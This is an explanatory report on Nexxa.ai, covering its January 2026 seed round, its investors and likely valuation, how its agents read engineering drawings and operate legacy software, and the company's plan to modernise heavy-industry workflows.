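# Nexxa.ai's $9 million seed round and its AI agents for heavy industry

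## The company and the terms of the round

Nexxa.ai is a startup in Sunnyvale, California, that builds AI agents for engineers in heavy industry, mainly in rail, construction and manufacturing. On 21 January 2026 it announced a $9 million seed round, an early sale of shares that usually pays for building a product and finding the first customers. Construct Capital, a venture capital firm specialising in industrial companies, led the round. a16z speedrun, the startup programme of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part along with other existing investors. In its press release, *Nexxa.ai raises $9M Seed round to turbocharge specialized AI* (2026), the company put its total funding at $14 million.

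Nexxa wants to use the money to put its agents to work at more companies in rail, construction, manufacturing and other critical infrastructure, Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Nexxa.ai* on the day of the announcement. The company also tied the money to a plan to multiply its revenue by ten during 2026. It has not published a budget showing how much will go to engineers, sales or computing.

### What the company sells

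An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software as it goes. A chatbot can answer a question about a parts list, while an agent might open the list, look up each part in a second program and enter the prices in a third.

Much of the software Nexxa's agents work with is legacy software, meaning older programs, often built in-house, that a company still depends on. In *Meet Nexxa*, a post for the Nexxa investor Propeller Ventures, Fox (2025) described these programs as decades-old tools that are critical to the business and have been hard to automate. Replacing them is expensive and disrupts work, so Nexxa leaves them in place and runs its agents on top of them through a platform called Nitro.

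Nexxa installs its agents with the help of forward-deployed engineers, who work with one customer at a time to fit the software to that customer's work. In *Nexxa.ai*, an undated interview with the business site Pulse 2.0, chief executive Wehn said that teams of these engineers can have a system in production within weeks.

### The founders and the first two years

Philipp Wehn, Nexxa's chief executive, previously worked in sales strategy, innovation and new ventures at the German industrial group Siemens and at Enlighted, a Siemens subsidiary that works on connected devices. Wehn also worked for the consulting firm Kearney. In *Philipp Wehn*, a questionnaire on the website of the investor a16z speedrun, Wehn traced the idea for Nexxa to managing 18 engineers in the last job before founding the company. The engineers were doing manual work while AI was starting to take over tasks in marketing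 and sales.

DH Huang, the co-founder and chief technology officer, grew up in Silicon Valley making circuit boards and radio antennas. Huang has more than 20 years' experience in software, IT and manufacturing, and a master's degree in cybersecurity from the University of California, Berkeley. These details come from the company profile *Nexxa.ai* on the site of its investor, a16z speedrun, so they are the founders' own account or close to it.

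Sources disagree about when Nexxa was founded. The company's first funding announcement, *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries* (2025), gives May 2024, and the trade press has followed it, for example SiliconANGLE's *Nexxa.ai raises $9M to streamline the world's industrial backbone with AI* (2026). But a16z speedrun's profile gives 2023, as does Nasdaq Private Market's *Nexxa.ai Stock*, a listing on a marketplace for shares in private companies. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. The founders may have started work before they set up the company, or one listing may have copied an error from the other. May 2024 is the better date to use because it comes from the company and is the only one that includes a month.

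The dates after the founding are firmer. Nexxa announced its first outside funding and its place in the fifth cohort of speedrun on 21 July 2025. That cohort most likely ran from 28 July to 10 October, the dates that Andrew Chen, the a16z partner who runs the programme, gave for the next intake in *Why a16z is investing up to $1M in very early stage startups* (2025). Nexxa launched Nitro on 30 September, while the cohort was still under way (*Nexxa.ai Launches Nexxa Nitro to Bring Applied AI*, 2025). The seed announcement followed less than four months later.

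### From the SAFE to the seed round

Startups usually raise money in stages. Pre-seed money comes first, often before the product is finished, followed by the seed round. The next round, the Series A, is normally much larger, and a company raises it once it has paying customers and wants to grow. The legal form of the investment also tends to change between stages, and for Nexxa it determines how much outsiders can know about the company's value.

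Most pre-seed investors sign a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") instead of buying shares outright. This contract gives them shares later, when the company next sells shares at a set price. The common version includes a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money will turn into shares. For example, under the standard offer in a16z speedrun's *The Deal*, speedrun pays $500,000 for 10% of the company, which implies a $5 million valuation. If the company then sells 20% of itself to new investors, every existing stake shrinks by a fifth, and speedrun's 10% becomes 8%.

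In a priced round, by contrast, investors buy shares straight away at an agreed price, and that price fixes a valuation. The sum is simple:

valuation after the round = money raised ÷ share of the company sold

A company that sells 20% of itself for $9 million is worth $45 million after the investment. Startups have been putting off selling shares at a set price. In 2025, founders raised larger sums on SAFEs and similar contracts before doing so, according to *State of Pre-Seed*, a review by Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups.

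Wehn told Axios in July 2025 that Nexxa's $4.4 million pre-seed was a SAFE. Speedrun led the round. The other investors included the venture firms Augment Ventures, Propeller Ventures, Plug and Play, Beat Ventures, SBI and Untapped Ventures, the investor group Cross Atlantic Angels, and two individuals, Rick Berry and Pat McCarthy. Nexxa said at the time that it would spend the money on engineers and entering more industries.

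This was a large sum for a pre-seed. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) reported that few pre-seed deals in the second quarter of 2026 exceeded $2.5 million, and that those that did typically combined ten or more separate contracts. Nexxa named ten backers and indicated there were others, which fits that pattern.

Wehn also told Axios in July 2025 that the company aimed to raise up to another $10 million in priced equity in the fourth quarter. Nexxa announced the $9 million seed round three weeks after that quarter ended, but it may have closed the round on schedule, since companies often announce a round some time after closing it. The round was probably priced equity, given the plan, but neither Nexxa nor the reporters who covered the announcement specified the form.

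Nexxa says it has raised $14 million in total, but $4.4 million and $9 million add up to $13.4 million. Rounding does not explain the difference, because $13.4 million rounds down to $13 million. StartupIntros, a database of startup investments, and the job site Rocketlist both give the total as $13 million. No published source accounts for the missing $0.6 million.

Nexxa's press release describes the $14 million as "including" the pre-seed, so the total may also include money the company never announced separately. If speedrun invested its standard $500,000 on top of the $4.4 million, the total would be $13.9 million, which rounds to $14 million. This is conjecture. Speedrun's money may just as well be part of the $4.4 million, and a small early investment from someone else could equally explain the gap. The discrepancy is small, about 4% of the total, but the announced rounds add up to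 only $13.4 million.

Nexxa has not disclosed its valuation. The press release and the news reports of the round do not give one, and StartupIntros leaves the field blank. US companies that sell shares privately often have to file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A general web search in early December 2026 found no Form D from Nexxa, but one may exist, because general search engines cover the SEC's filing database, EDGAR, poorly. A filing would show how much the company had sold and when it began selling, but the form does not ask for a valuation.

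The size of the round can be used to estimate a range of ordinary valuations. Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, reported from Carta's records that the median startup sold between 19% and 20% of itself in a seed round at the end of 2025. On those terms, a $9 million round implies a valuation of $45 million to $47 million. The figure would be $60 million if Nexxa had sold only 15%, and $36 million if it had sold 25%. All of these are well above the $24 million median that Dowd gives for seed-stage companies in the same quarter, but that follows from the size of the round and doesn't show what Construct actually paid.

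### Construct Capital and a16z speedrun

Dayna Grayson and Rachel Holt started Construct Capital in 2020. Grayson had been a partner at the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, and Holt had been an early employee and later a senior executive at Uber. The firm invests in what it calls foundational industries: manufacturing, logistics and transportation, defence, and energy. Nexxa fits this focus, as do other companies in the firm's portfolio, including Hadrian, which automates the making of precision parts, and Copia Automation, which supplies tools to people who write software for industrial machines.

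In March 2025 Construct closed its third fund at $300 million, bringing the money it manages to $750 million. Chowdhry (2025), in *Construct Capital*, reported that the firm usually invests $2 million to $10 million in companies between the seed stage and Series A, and that it planned to back around two dozen companies from the new fund. That averages about $12.5 million per company before the firm's fees, which is more than its largest usual cheque, so Construct has presumably kept money back for later rounds in the companies it likes. It has not publicly committed to Nexxa's next round.

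Construct's share of the $9 million is not public. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms and invests the most, and even the full $9 million would fall within Construct's usual investment range. Construct must have invested less than that, since Nexxa described speedrun's participation as significant. Camila Key Saruhashi, an early-stage investor at Construct, spoke for the firm in the announcement, and StartupIntros credits Saruhashi with leading the deal.

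Speedrun takes in startups in groups, works closely with them for about three months and then presents them to other investors at a demonstration day. On its standard terms it invests up to $1 million in each startup, with $500,000 for 10% at the start and another $500,000 in the company's next round if that round comes within 18 months. Nexxa's seed round came well within that time. Speedrun also asks for a pro rata right, which lets it buy enough shares in later rounds to maintain its percentage stake, but it takes no board seat.

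Besides cash, each company gets credits for cloud computing, AI models and other software. Speedrun valued these credits at more than $5 million per company in April 2026, when it invited startups to apply for its seventh cohort (Behrouzan and Lu, 2026, *Applications for a16z speedrun SR007 are now open*). The offer has grown to more than $10 million for the cohort that begins in February 2027, according to a16z speedrun's *SR008*. The credits are list-price discounts from suppliers and should not be counted as funding, but they can replace a good deal of spending for a young company that runs AI models all day.

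Whether Nexxa accepted exactly these terms is not public either. If it did, the other pre-seed investors almost certainly came in at a higher cap, perhaps a much higher one. At speedrun's price of $500,000 for 10%, the full $4.4 million would have bought 88% of the company, which founders would be very unlikely to accept.

Selection for speedrun is a weaker endorsement than being picked individually by a partner at the main a16z firm. According to Behrouzan and Lu, the programme had invested over $300 million in more than 250 companies by April 2026. Its decision to invest again in January 2026 is better evidence of confidence, though up to $500,000 of that investment may have been part of the original deal.

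### How the round compares with others

Nine million dollars is a large seed round, though not an exceptional one. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *Venture Monitor*, used data from the research firm PitchBook and found that the median US seed deal was $3.0 million in the first half of 2026, down from $3.5 million in 2025. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, found a higher median of $4.1 million for the six months to July 2026, counting only software companies that keep their records with Carta and excluding top-ups to earlier rounds.

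| | Seed round | Series A | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexxa | $9 million | $20–30 million (planned) | Company announcement; Axios |
| Median US deal, first half of 2026 | $3.0 million | $19.4 million | Stanford and colleagues |
| Median software company on Carta, six months to July 2026 | $4.1 million | $14.4 million | Walker |

Nexxa's round was between two and three times the typical size. Of US seed deals above $200,000 in 2025, 75% were for $5 million or less and 9% were for $10 million or more, according to Crunchbase figures summarised by the website Pipeline Road (2026). Nexxa's $9 million round falls in the 16% between. Around 360 startups raised a bigger seed round that year.

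The size of the round also reflects the market, in which investors have been putting more money into fewer young companies. Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer who advises startups and their backers, told Dowd that a firm that would once have written three seed cheques of $3 million now writes one of $9 million, which happens to be the size of Nexxa's round. Total seed investment has fallen over the same period. *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* (Neville, 2026) reports that seed investment on Carta dropped from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, an early count that late entries will raise somewhat. Nexxa therefore raised a large round at a time when many startups raised no money.

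### The planned Series A

Wehn told Axios at the time of the seed round that Nexxa was targeting a Series A of $20 million to $30 million in the first quarter of 2027. The lower end of that range is close to PitchBook's median, so the amount is not especially ambitious. Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the early-stage investor Renegade Partners, told Fortune that even $25 million to $50 million is no longer high for a Series A.

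The harder part is getting a Series A round at all. In *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances*, Chittum (2026) reported from Crunchbase data that US startups raised $42 billion in Series A funding from January to October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, but that the number of rounds stayed near its recent average of 1,200 a year. Investors also expect more. Wincek told Chittum that $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's continuing contracts, used to be enough for a Series A and is now about what a startup needs for a decent seed round. Nexxa does not publish its revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to what Series A investors now expect.

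News searches in early December 2026 found no announcements from Nexxa after February of that year, either of further funding or about whether the Series A is on schedule. The company appears to have grown. An undated Rocketlist listing, which already includes the seed money, shows 26 employees and five open positions, while speedrun's profile, also undated, shows nine employees. Wehn's target quarter does not begin until January 2027, and startups seldom discuss a round while raising it, so the lack of news is weak evidence either way.

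## How Nexxa's agents work inside engineering software

A Nexxa agent reads the documents and drawings that describe a job, applies the customer's rules to what it finds, and enters the result in the programs the customer already uses. Nexxa has described this only in outline, mostly in press releases, interviews and job advertisements. But many companies' products use the same underlying methods, so it is possible to explain how a system like this works without knowing every detail of Nexxa's version.

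Nexxa has given the most detail about its software for lighting. In *AI Startup Nexxa.ai Launches Early Adopter Program for Forward-Thinking Lighting Reps* (2025), it offered the software to agencies that represent lighting manufacturers and price jobs for contractors. The software automates takeoffs (counting and measuring items on drawings), speeds up quoting, and produces "Spot & Dot" diagrams. Nexxa does not define that term, but it presumably means plans marked with the position of each light or control.

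### Reading a drawing

A circle with a cross through it on an engineering drawing may stand for a light fitting on one project and a valve on another, so the reader has to check the legend. To price the work, software must turn the drawing into a table with a row for each item and columns for its type, quantity and location.

How hard a drawing is for a program to read depends partly on the file. A drawing exported from design software often stores its lines and letters as coordinates, so a program can read the text exactly. A scan contains only pixels, so the program first has to recover the letters through optical character recognition (OCR). Even an exported drawing may not record that a particular circle is a light fitting.

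A detection model usually finds the symbols. Developers train it on drawings with hand-marked symbols. On a new drawing, the model outputs a box around each symbol it finds, a label such as "light fitting", and a confidence score. Large sheets are difficult because a small symbol can shrink to a few pixels when the model processes the whole sheet at once. Developers often solve this by cutting the sheet into overlapping tiles, running the model on each one, and removing duplicate detections where the tiles overlap.

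The software then has to link the label "A1" to the fitting beside it and to the row for A1 in the schedule, a table on the drawing that gives the make, power and finish of each type. A label attached to the wrong symbol is easy to miss because it still produces a believable row in the table.

The software must also calculate lengths. On a drawing at a scale of 1:100, a line 310 millimetres long represents 31 metres of cable tray. A flat plan does not show where the tray runs up or down a wall, so the software must add those sections using other drawings or a rule about ceiling heights.

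Trimble, a large supplier of construction software, already sells tools that do much of this for electrical and mechanical contractors. PHCPPros reported that the tools automatically set the scale and name of each sheet, then recognise, label and count symbols such as switches and light fixtures. They also calculate lengths of conduit, the tubing that carries cables, including the vertical sections. Trimble told AEC Magazine that the system had detected more than three million symbols and cut the time spent on manual recognition by over 50%. Those figures don't show how many symbols the system missed.

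A multimodal model, which handles text and images together, can do several of these steps at once. It can also interpret a written note such as "all fittings in the wash bay to be sealed", which a symbol detector would miss. Nexxa seems to want both kinds of model. In an undated advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer*, it describes a platform that combines computer vision with multimodal models. In another, for an *Applied AI Engineer*, it asks for experience with OCR, detection and segmentation (marking the exact area of an image that an object or room occupies), and lists several freely available vision models as a plus. These advertisements show the skills Nexxa wants to hire, but the finished product may use other technology.

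### Working in the customer's programs

After getting the data, the agent has to enter it into another program. The simplest way is through an API, which lets one program give instructions to another without using its on-screen interface. The agent sends a structured message, such as "add part 4471, quantity 48", and gets back a confirmation or an error.

Many older industrial programs have no API. Nexxa trains computer vision models to operate these programs through the screen, Wehn said in an interview with the trade site TechIntelPro, *Philipp Wehn on Innovating Heavy Industry the AI Way* (2025). This is a form of computer use, in which an agent reads the screen, then clicks and types as a person would. Old systems without APIs have kept a lot of work manual in both heavy industry and financial services. In *Computer use agents*, an article for the bank Citi's venture capital arm, Rastogi,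 Zec and Bodiu consider the approach especially promising in financial services for this reason.

Computer use works as a loop:

1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. The model identifies the buttons, boxes and text in the image and compares them with the task.
3. It chooses one action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a number.
4. Ordinary software carries out the action.
5. The agent takes another screenshot and checks whether the expected change has happened. If so, it moves on to the next action. If not, it tries again, tries something else or asks for help.

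The check in the last step matters most because a click in the wrong box may produce no warning, whereas an API normally reports a failure. For example, if the agent types a quantity into the price field, the old program may accept it. NVIDIA's general description of agents, *Autonomous AI Agents*, includes a similar check, in which the agent evaluates the effect of each action and adjusts its approach.

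Earlier automation software had no such loop. Robotic process automation (RPA) copies data between programs by replaying recorded mouse movements and keystrokes or by following if-then rules. Businesses were spending an estimated $6 billion a year on it by early 2024, according to Fortune (2024). RPA works well as long as the screen stays the same, but if an update moves a button, a simple recording will click where the button used to be. Fox, the Nexxa investor, argued that such tools "crumble" in the fragmented, visual programs engineers use.

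Computer use is more flexible but slower and more expensive to run, because a model has to interpret a new image at almost every step. Some suppliers therefore combine the two methods. Cyberdesk, a startup that automates old Windows programs, has its agent learn a task once and then repeat it as a fixed routine, which the company says is at least three times as fast. If something unexpected appears, such as a pop-up window, the system hands control back to the agent. Nexxa has not said whether it combines the methods this way.

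An agent can also control a program that runs in a web browser through the code of the page. Nexxa's *Forward Deployed Engineer* job advertisement mentions Selenium and Playwright, two tools that find buttons in that code instead of recognising them in a picture. It also asks for experience in automating desktop programs on Windows and Linux. Nexxa's engineers probably choose the most reliable method for each program and rely on reading the screen only when nothing else works.

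Untapped Ventures, which invested in both of Nexxa's rounds, wrote in January 2026 that the company's agents work directly in AutoCAD, a widely used drafting program, much as a human engineer would. That wording suggests that the agents click and type on the screen, but they could also draw by sending commands through AutoCAD's long-standing programming interfaces. Untapped does not specify which method Nexxa uses, though sending commands would be easier to make reliable.

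### Dividing a job among several agents

Nexxa calls Nitro a "multi-agent orchestration" platform. An orchestration layer is software that splits a job into tasks, assigns each task to an agent, keeps track of the order and passes the results along. One agent can read the drawings while another reads the written specification, but an agent that looks up parts must wait until both have finished. If one task fails, the layer can run it again without restarting the job.

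When the work is split among several agents instead of given to one, each agent needs only a short set of instructions and a few tools, which leaves less room for confusion. Each also needs fewer permissions, so the agent that reads drawings doesn't need to be able to change prices. The main drawback is that an early mistake, such as a misread quantity, affects the work of every later agent. A well-designed layer therefore checks the results at each handover, for example by rejecting any item that has no part number.

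Nexxa says in *Now is the moment to rebuild the industrial backbone with AI* (2026), an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, that some of its agents analyse network configurations, others evaluate project plans, and others reconcile data held in several systems. It has not published a diagram of how the agents fit together or said how many a typical job involves. Other companies are building similar systems for factories. NVIDIA (2026), for example, published a blueprint for coordinating several agents that investigate production problems, such as a failed circuit board.

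### The rules console

Customers or Nexxa's engineers control the agents through what the company calls a rule-based management console. According to the *Now is the moment* article, the console keeps the work compliant and explainable, and every action can be audited.

Fixed rules are useful because AI models are not fully predictable. A model instructed never to replace a fire-rated part with a cheaper one will usually comply, but an ordinary program that blocks the substitution will do so every time, provided the data correctly identify the part as fire-rated. A console could hold many such rules, covering which suppliers to use, how much discount to allow and which estimates need a second signature. These examples are plausible but hypothetical. Nexxa has not published any of its rules or explained who can change them.

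The agents' work may also be only partly "explainable." A log can record that an agent counted 46 fittings on a given sheet, applied a given rule and entered a given part number, so an engineer can trace where an error began. It will not necessarily record why the vision model identified a smudge as a fitting. The log may well be enough for estimating work, because an engineer who can see the drawing can correct the count without understanding the model.

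Nexxa and its backers describe the agents' independence differently. Wehn told TechIntelPro that engineers review and approve all output before it reaches production or customers. Fox compared the product to a digital intern that learns by watching engineers and then becomes a "fully autonomous colleague". They may both be accurate if Wehn was describing the product in 2025 and Fox the ambition behind it.

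### Shared software and engineers on site

Nexxa's forward-deployed engineers start each installation from a shared set of components and add custom work. The launch announcement, *Nexxa.ai Launches Nexxa Nitro*, calls Nitro a "two-sided" platform without explaining the term. Most likely, Nexxa's engineers use one side to build the agents, and the customer's engineers use the other to work with those agents.

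The job advertisements show most clearly how Nexxa divides the work. A customer solutions architect breaks down a customer's requirements and decides which parts Nexxa already has, which it must build for that customer, and which it should add to the platform for everyone. The architect also plans the connections to the customer's main systems, including enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which handles orders, stock and accounts, and manufacturing execution systems, which track work on the factory floor. Applied AI engineers then build and test the installation, often at the customer's site. A product manager looks for needs that several customers share and turns them into standard features.

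That last advertisement, from 2026, uses the name NitroOS and lists four modules: an AI assistant, a customer interface, an "intelligence graph" and agent workflows. Nexxa does not explain the intelligence graph. In similar products, this kind of graph stores the connections between things, such as which drawing a pump appears on, which supplier it comes from and which seal it needs. Agents can then look up a connection instead of working it out again for every job.

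In the advertisement, Nexxa also asks for someone who understands the trade-off between customising the software for each customer and building a platform that can grow. For example, two rail companies may both need an agent that checks signalling plans, but if they use different symbols, rules and estimating programs, much of the second installation will be new work. Nexxa has not published how much of its software carries over from one customer to the next.

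### From Full Self Computing to Nitro

Nexxa sold its earlier product under a different name, Full Self Computing, and with a different pitch. A July 2025 entry on the startup database Founderlodge describes it as "cognitive" robotic process automation, which uses AI to adapt when conditions change. Customers paid according to use, with nothing upfront, and did not need much technical expertise. The entry presents the product as suitable for companies of any size and lists finance and procurement alongside engineering. The job site Simplify has an undated description of what may be an even older version, a tool that connects to a company's existing automations and repairs them when they break.

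By the summer of 2025 Nexxa was focusing on engineers. Its July funding announcement, *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries*, described agents that connect to engineering tools and estimating systems. The lighting programme followed in August and Nitro in September. In November, *Nexxa.ai Expands Early Adopter Program Following Strong Industry Response* (2025) announced that Nexxa had extended the lighting product beyond quoting to cover a project from first inquiry to the submittal, the package of product documents a supplier sends for approval before delivery.

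Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that Nexxa had moved from early specialised deployments to a platform that can manage many agents. The basic technique seems to have stayed the same. Fox was already describing a mixture of computer vision, language models and agents operating old programs in July 2025, two months before Nitro. Nitro appears to have added the console, coordination between agents, and a standard way for Nexxa's engineers to build installations.

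Nexxa's commercial offer changed at least as much. Customers were not supposed to need technical help with Full Self Computing, while Nitro comes with a team of engineers. Nexxa has not published Nitro's prices, so it is unclear whether any customers still pay by use. Siemens's partner page for Nexxa still describes agents "powered by Full Self Computing" that observe, adapt and correct themselves, although Simplify reports that Siemens updated the listing in August 2026.

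Nexxa plans to eventually replace the old software its agents now run on top of, so a customer who buys Nitro to keep its existing programs may be taking the first step towards replacing them. The *Now is the moment* article sets out three stages: connect the existing tools, automate the main workflows, and then rewrite and replace the old programs over five to seven years.

### An inquiry from start to finish

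The inquiry below is an example with invented items and prices. It features an electrical parts supplier because Nexxa has published more about that kind of work than any other.

A contractor fitting out a train depot might email the supplier a parts list, a written specification and six floor plans. Without AI, an employee would go through the documents line by line and type a list of parts into the supplier's system. Parspec, which sells software to lighting agencies, described this routine in Electrical Trends' *Parspec Launches Sales Management for Lighting Agents* (2026). It added that the knowledge of which product can replace another is often only in an employee's head. Parspec also estimates that agencies now handle about 15 times as many products as they did a decade ago.

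Two agents extract the items. One sorts the attachments and notes the deadline. The other finds the schedule on the drawings, which lists type A1 as a sealed 40-watt light fitting, and counts 46 A1 symbols on the plans. The contractor's list has 48. The supplier's rule for this case is to quote the customer's number and flag the difference. The second agent also measures 31 metres of cable tray on the plan and adds two 3-metre vertical sections, for a total of 37 metres. The supplier sells tray in 3-metre lengths, so the job needs 13.

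A third agent matches the fittings to the supplier's catalogue. The specification names one from a manufacturer the supplier doesn't carry, so the agent searches for sealed 40-watt fittings and finds two. One hangs from a chain, but the drawings require a fitting fixed to the ceiling, so the agent picks the other and marks it as a substitution. Matching calls for more judgement than the other steps, and a company's past sales can help. Mercura, a startup that automates quotes for distributors, suggests matches based partly on the customer's sales history.

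A fourth agent fills in the estimate in the supplier's estimating program, which is 20 years old and has no API. The agent opens a new estimate on the screen, types the first part number and waits for the description to appear. It checks that the description matches the fitting it chose before entering the quantity. The program then calculates the prices and takes off the contractor's usual 10% discount.

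| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Total | Flag for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed light fitting, 40 watts | 48 | $110 | $5,280 | Substitution; 46 counted on the plans |
| Cable tray, 3-metre length | 13 | $40 | $520 | Vertical sections assumed to be 3 metres |
| Discount, 10% | | | −$580 | |
| Draft estimate | | | $5,220 | |

The agent hands the draft estimate to an engineer, who opens it with the flags beside it and the counted symbols highlighted on the plans. A note about a staircase was covering two fittings, so the correct count is 48. The engineer accepts the substitution, corrects the height of one vertical section and sends the estimate to the contractor.

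The agents have saved the engineer most of the typing and counting, but only because the flags showed exactly which items were doubtful. If the software had missed the same two fittings and the contractor had not supplied a list, the agents would have had no difference to flag. The engineer would then have had to recount the plans to find the error, which is much of the work the system was meant to remove.

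### What Nexxa has not disclosed

Nexxa does not name the models its agents use. They could be general models from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, freely available models that Nexxa has trained further, models of its own, or a mixture. The *Applied AI Engineer* advertisement lists prompt engineering and model selection as duties, which suggests that Nexxa relies at least partly on models built by others. Wehn's remark about training computer vision models, from an August 2025 interview, suggests that Nexxa also trains some models itself. General models have improved so much since then that the company may have changed its approach.

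How Nexxa handles customers' data is also unclear. The company advertises for engineers who can install AI both in the cloud and on a customer's own computers, but it has not said which arrangement its customers use, or whether it trains models for one customer on another's drawings. A supplier with confidential drawings would need to know this before signing a contract.

Nexxa has published no error rates. In *Nexxa.AI to Debut New Lighting Capabilities at LEDucation 2026* (2026), it told lighting companies that its software had cut hours of work to minutes without losing accuracy, but it gave no measurements of time or accuracy. Useful measures would be how many items the agents missed or misidentified on a set of real drawings, and how long engineers then spent on corrections.

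The launch announcement calls Nitro "patented" but gives no patent number. A web search in early December 2026 found no patent in Nexxa's name, but it did not cover the patent offices' own registers, so one may exist. The US patent office publishes every ordinary patent it grants, so a patent on Nitro should appear there, perhaps under the name of a founder or a company that licensed it to Nexxa. Nexxa may also have only applied for a patent, in which case the correct term would be "patent pending".

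Other companies already hold patents in this area. One, granted to the automation company Kofax and reported by Verdict, covers software that analyses an image of a program's screen, works out how the text relates to the buttons and other elements, and stores the result as structured data. Because a patent must cover something new, Nexxa could not have obtained one just for reading a screen this way.

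## The argument of Nexxa and its investors

Nexxa argues that industrial companies can modernise their work without first replacing the old programs they depend on. It gave the fullest version of this argument in the February 2026 article *Now is the moment*, which MEXC reposted, and its investors have given similar reasons for backing the company. The argument has four premises: engineers in heavy industry work across disconnected programs and spreadsheets, replacing those programs is too risky, AI can now handle exceptions well enough to work on top of the existing programs, and mid-sized firms have few other good options.

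### Adding AI to old software

A manufacturer might keep its orders in an ERP system, its production records in a manufacturing execution system, its design rules in a program an employee wrote years ago, and much of the rest in Excel or on paper. According to Nexxa, engineers connect these systems by hand and rely on "tribal knowledge", which is what experienced staff know but have never written down. For example, a rail operator that wants to improve its maintenance schedule has to cross-check the systems manually.

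Other companies in the field describe the same problem. In an article on Atira, a Munich startup that uses AI to prepare industrial bids, Fortune (2026) reported that a supplier can take weeks or even months to price a bid because its sales, technical, legal and commercial teams pass documents to one another manually. Atira has an interest in making the old process look slow, but its account comes from different customers from Nexxa's.

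Retirement makes the problem more urgent. Untapped Ventures says it invested in Nexxa partly because experienced engineers are retiring faster than companies can replace them. If only one engineer knows why a certain pump needs a non-standard seal, the company loses that knowledge when the engineer leaves. Nexxa wants its agents to capture such knowledge before then.

The second premise is that a broken connection between two programs is an annoyance in a consumer app but can stop production in a factory and cost millions. In the press release for the seed round, *Rebuilding America and the World's Industrial Backbone With AI* (2026), Camila Key Saruhashi of Construct described Nexxa's task as modernising industry "without ripping out everything that already works".

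Nexxa's own software carries some of the same risk. An agent that enters data in five programs adds five connections, and any of them can fail when a program changes. Nexxa limits the damage by keeping people in charge. Wehn told TechIntelPro that its AI does not design anything or make decisions on its own. A failed agent would usually delay an estimate or a plan, which is much less serious than stopping a machine. The premise is strongest for this kind of office work and weaker for agents that change live factory or railway data.

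Nexxa offers no measurements to support the third premise, that AI is now good enough. It says general models and agents can handle unstructured documents, local rules and exceptions reliably enough to match how engineers work, whereas older automation failed as soon as a job deviated from the predefined steps.

Sonali De Rycker, a partner at the venture firm Accel, went further in *Tackling Industrial AI's Last Mile Problem* (2026), arguing that the technology is no longer the main obstacle. Fewer than 10% of enterprises have agents in production at scale, De Rycker wrote, because their data, controls and connections between systems are not ready. If that is right, a supplier that sends engineers to fix those things has an advantage over one that only sells a model. But De Rycker gives no source for the figure, and it could also be low because agents still make too many mistakes for the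 work.

Construct has a broader reason for investing. Its co-founder Rachel Holt said in a Construct press release that the technologies of the last 25 years have not reached what the firm calls "foundational industries", which makes those industries a once-in-a-generation opportunity. According to Construct, industrial companies that put technology first grow by 19% and others by 4%. This difference doesn't prove that technology causes the growth, because fast-growing companies also have more money to spend on technology.

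Another possible explanation for the neglect is that these customers are hard to sell to. Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that heavy industry's slowness to adopt new technology has been Nexxa's biggest challenge. Nexxa argues that rising costs, energy demand and a shrinking workforce now put pressure on companies that could once wait.

### The case for mid-sized firms

Nexxa says the big software platforms have historically pursued contracts worth $10 million or more with national governments and the largest companies. Standard software is much cheaper, but its makers design it around needs that many businesses share. Between the two are operators, suppliers and project owners that could use a custom system but can't afford a contract that size. They still do much of their work in Excel and email.

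AI could change this by making custom systems cheaper to build. Without AI, a programmer has to anticipate every layout of a parts list that a customer might send. A model can interpret most layouts without being programmed for each one, so more of the software can be reused from one customer to the next. Nexxa adds that this approach works only if the supplier has a reusable platform, enough engineers to install it, and the trust of senior managers. It tries to sell to the managers responsible for a business unit's profit, who care about margins, output and risk.

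Nexxa's pitch also includes a small first contract. Wehn told TechIntelPro that many better-funded competitors demand large commitments upfront, while Nexxa starts small and expands as the software proves effective.

Ciridae, another startup, makes the same argument about mid-sized companies, including those in construction and industrial distribution. Its founders say that many of the businesses most exposed to AI are the least equipped to reorganise around it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Ciridae had raised $20 million in a seed round led by Accel, with Andreessen Horowitz taking part. Andreessen Horowitz has therefore backed the idea at least twice, though one of Ciridae's founders is a former partner there.

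Nexxa's public customer list is weak evidence for this premise. The company has named only Siemens and Matikon, and Siemens is one of the largest industrial companies in the world. Other customers have signed confidentiality agreements, and some may well be mid-sized. Small contracts also leave less money for on-site engineers, since a month of an engineer's time costs Nexxa about the same whatever the customer's size.

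### The three-stage plan

Nexxa plans to connect a customer's old tools, automate the main work, and then replace the old components over five to seven years. Suppose a rail company plans track maintenance with a 25-year-old scheduling program, a parts database and a spreadsheet of crew hours. In the first stage, agents read all three and point out conflicts, such as a job scheduled before its parts arrive. In the second, they draft the schedule and enter it in the old program once a planner approves it. In the third, the company replaces the old program with a new one built around AI.

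The third stage is hard to reconcile with Nexxa's other statements. In its January press release, Nexxa promised a platform that runs on top of existing engineering tools "rather than replacing" them, but the article proposing to replace legacy components appeared less than a month later. Nexxa probably plans to work on top of existing tools when a project begins and hopes to replace legacy components by the end. It could instead have meant to keep commercial products such as AutoCAD and replace only the programs that customers wrote themselves, but that seems unlikely because the press release gives homegrown software as its main example of what engineers use now.

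There is a good argument for this order. Old programs are dangerous to replace, largely because nobody knows everything they do. Agents that had worked in one for several years would leave a record of what went in, what came out and what the engineers corrected. Nexxa could then run the new program alongside the old one, compare the results and move functions across one at a time. Programmers call this the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and eventually replaces it. But the record would cover only the work the agents had done, so it might omit a function that planners use only after a flood.

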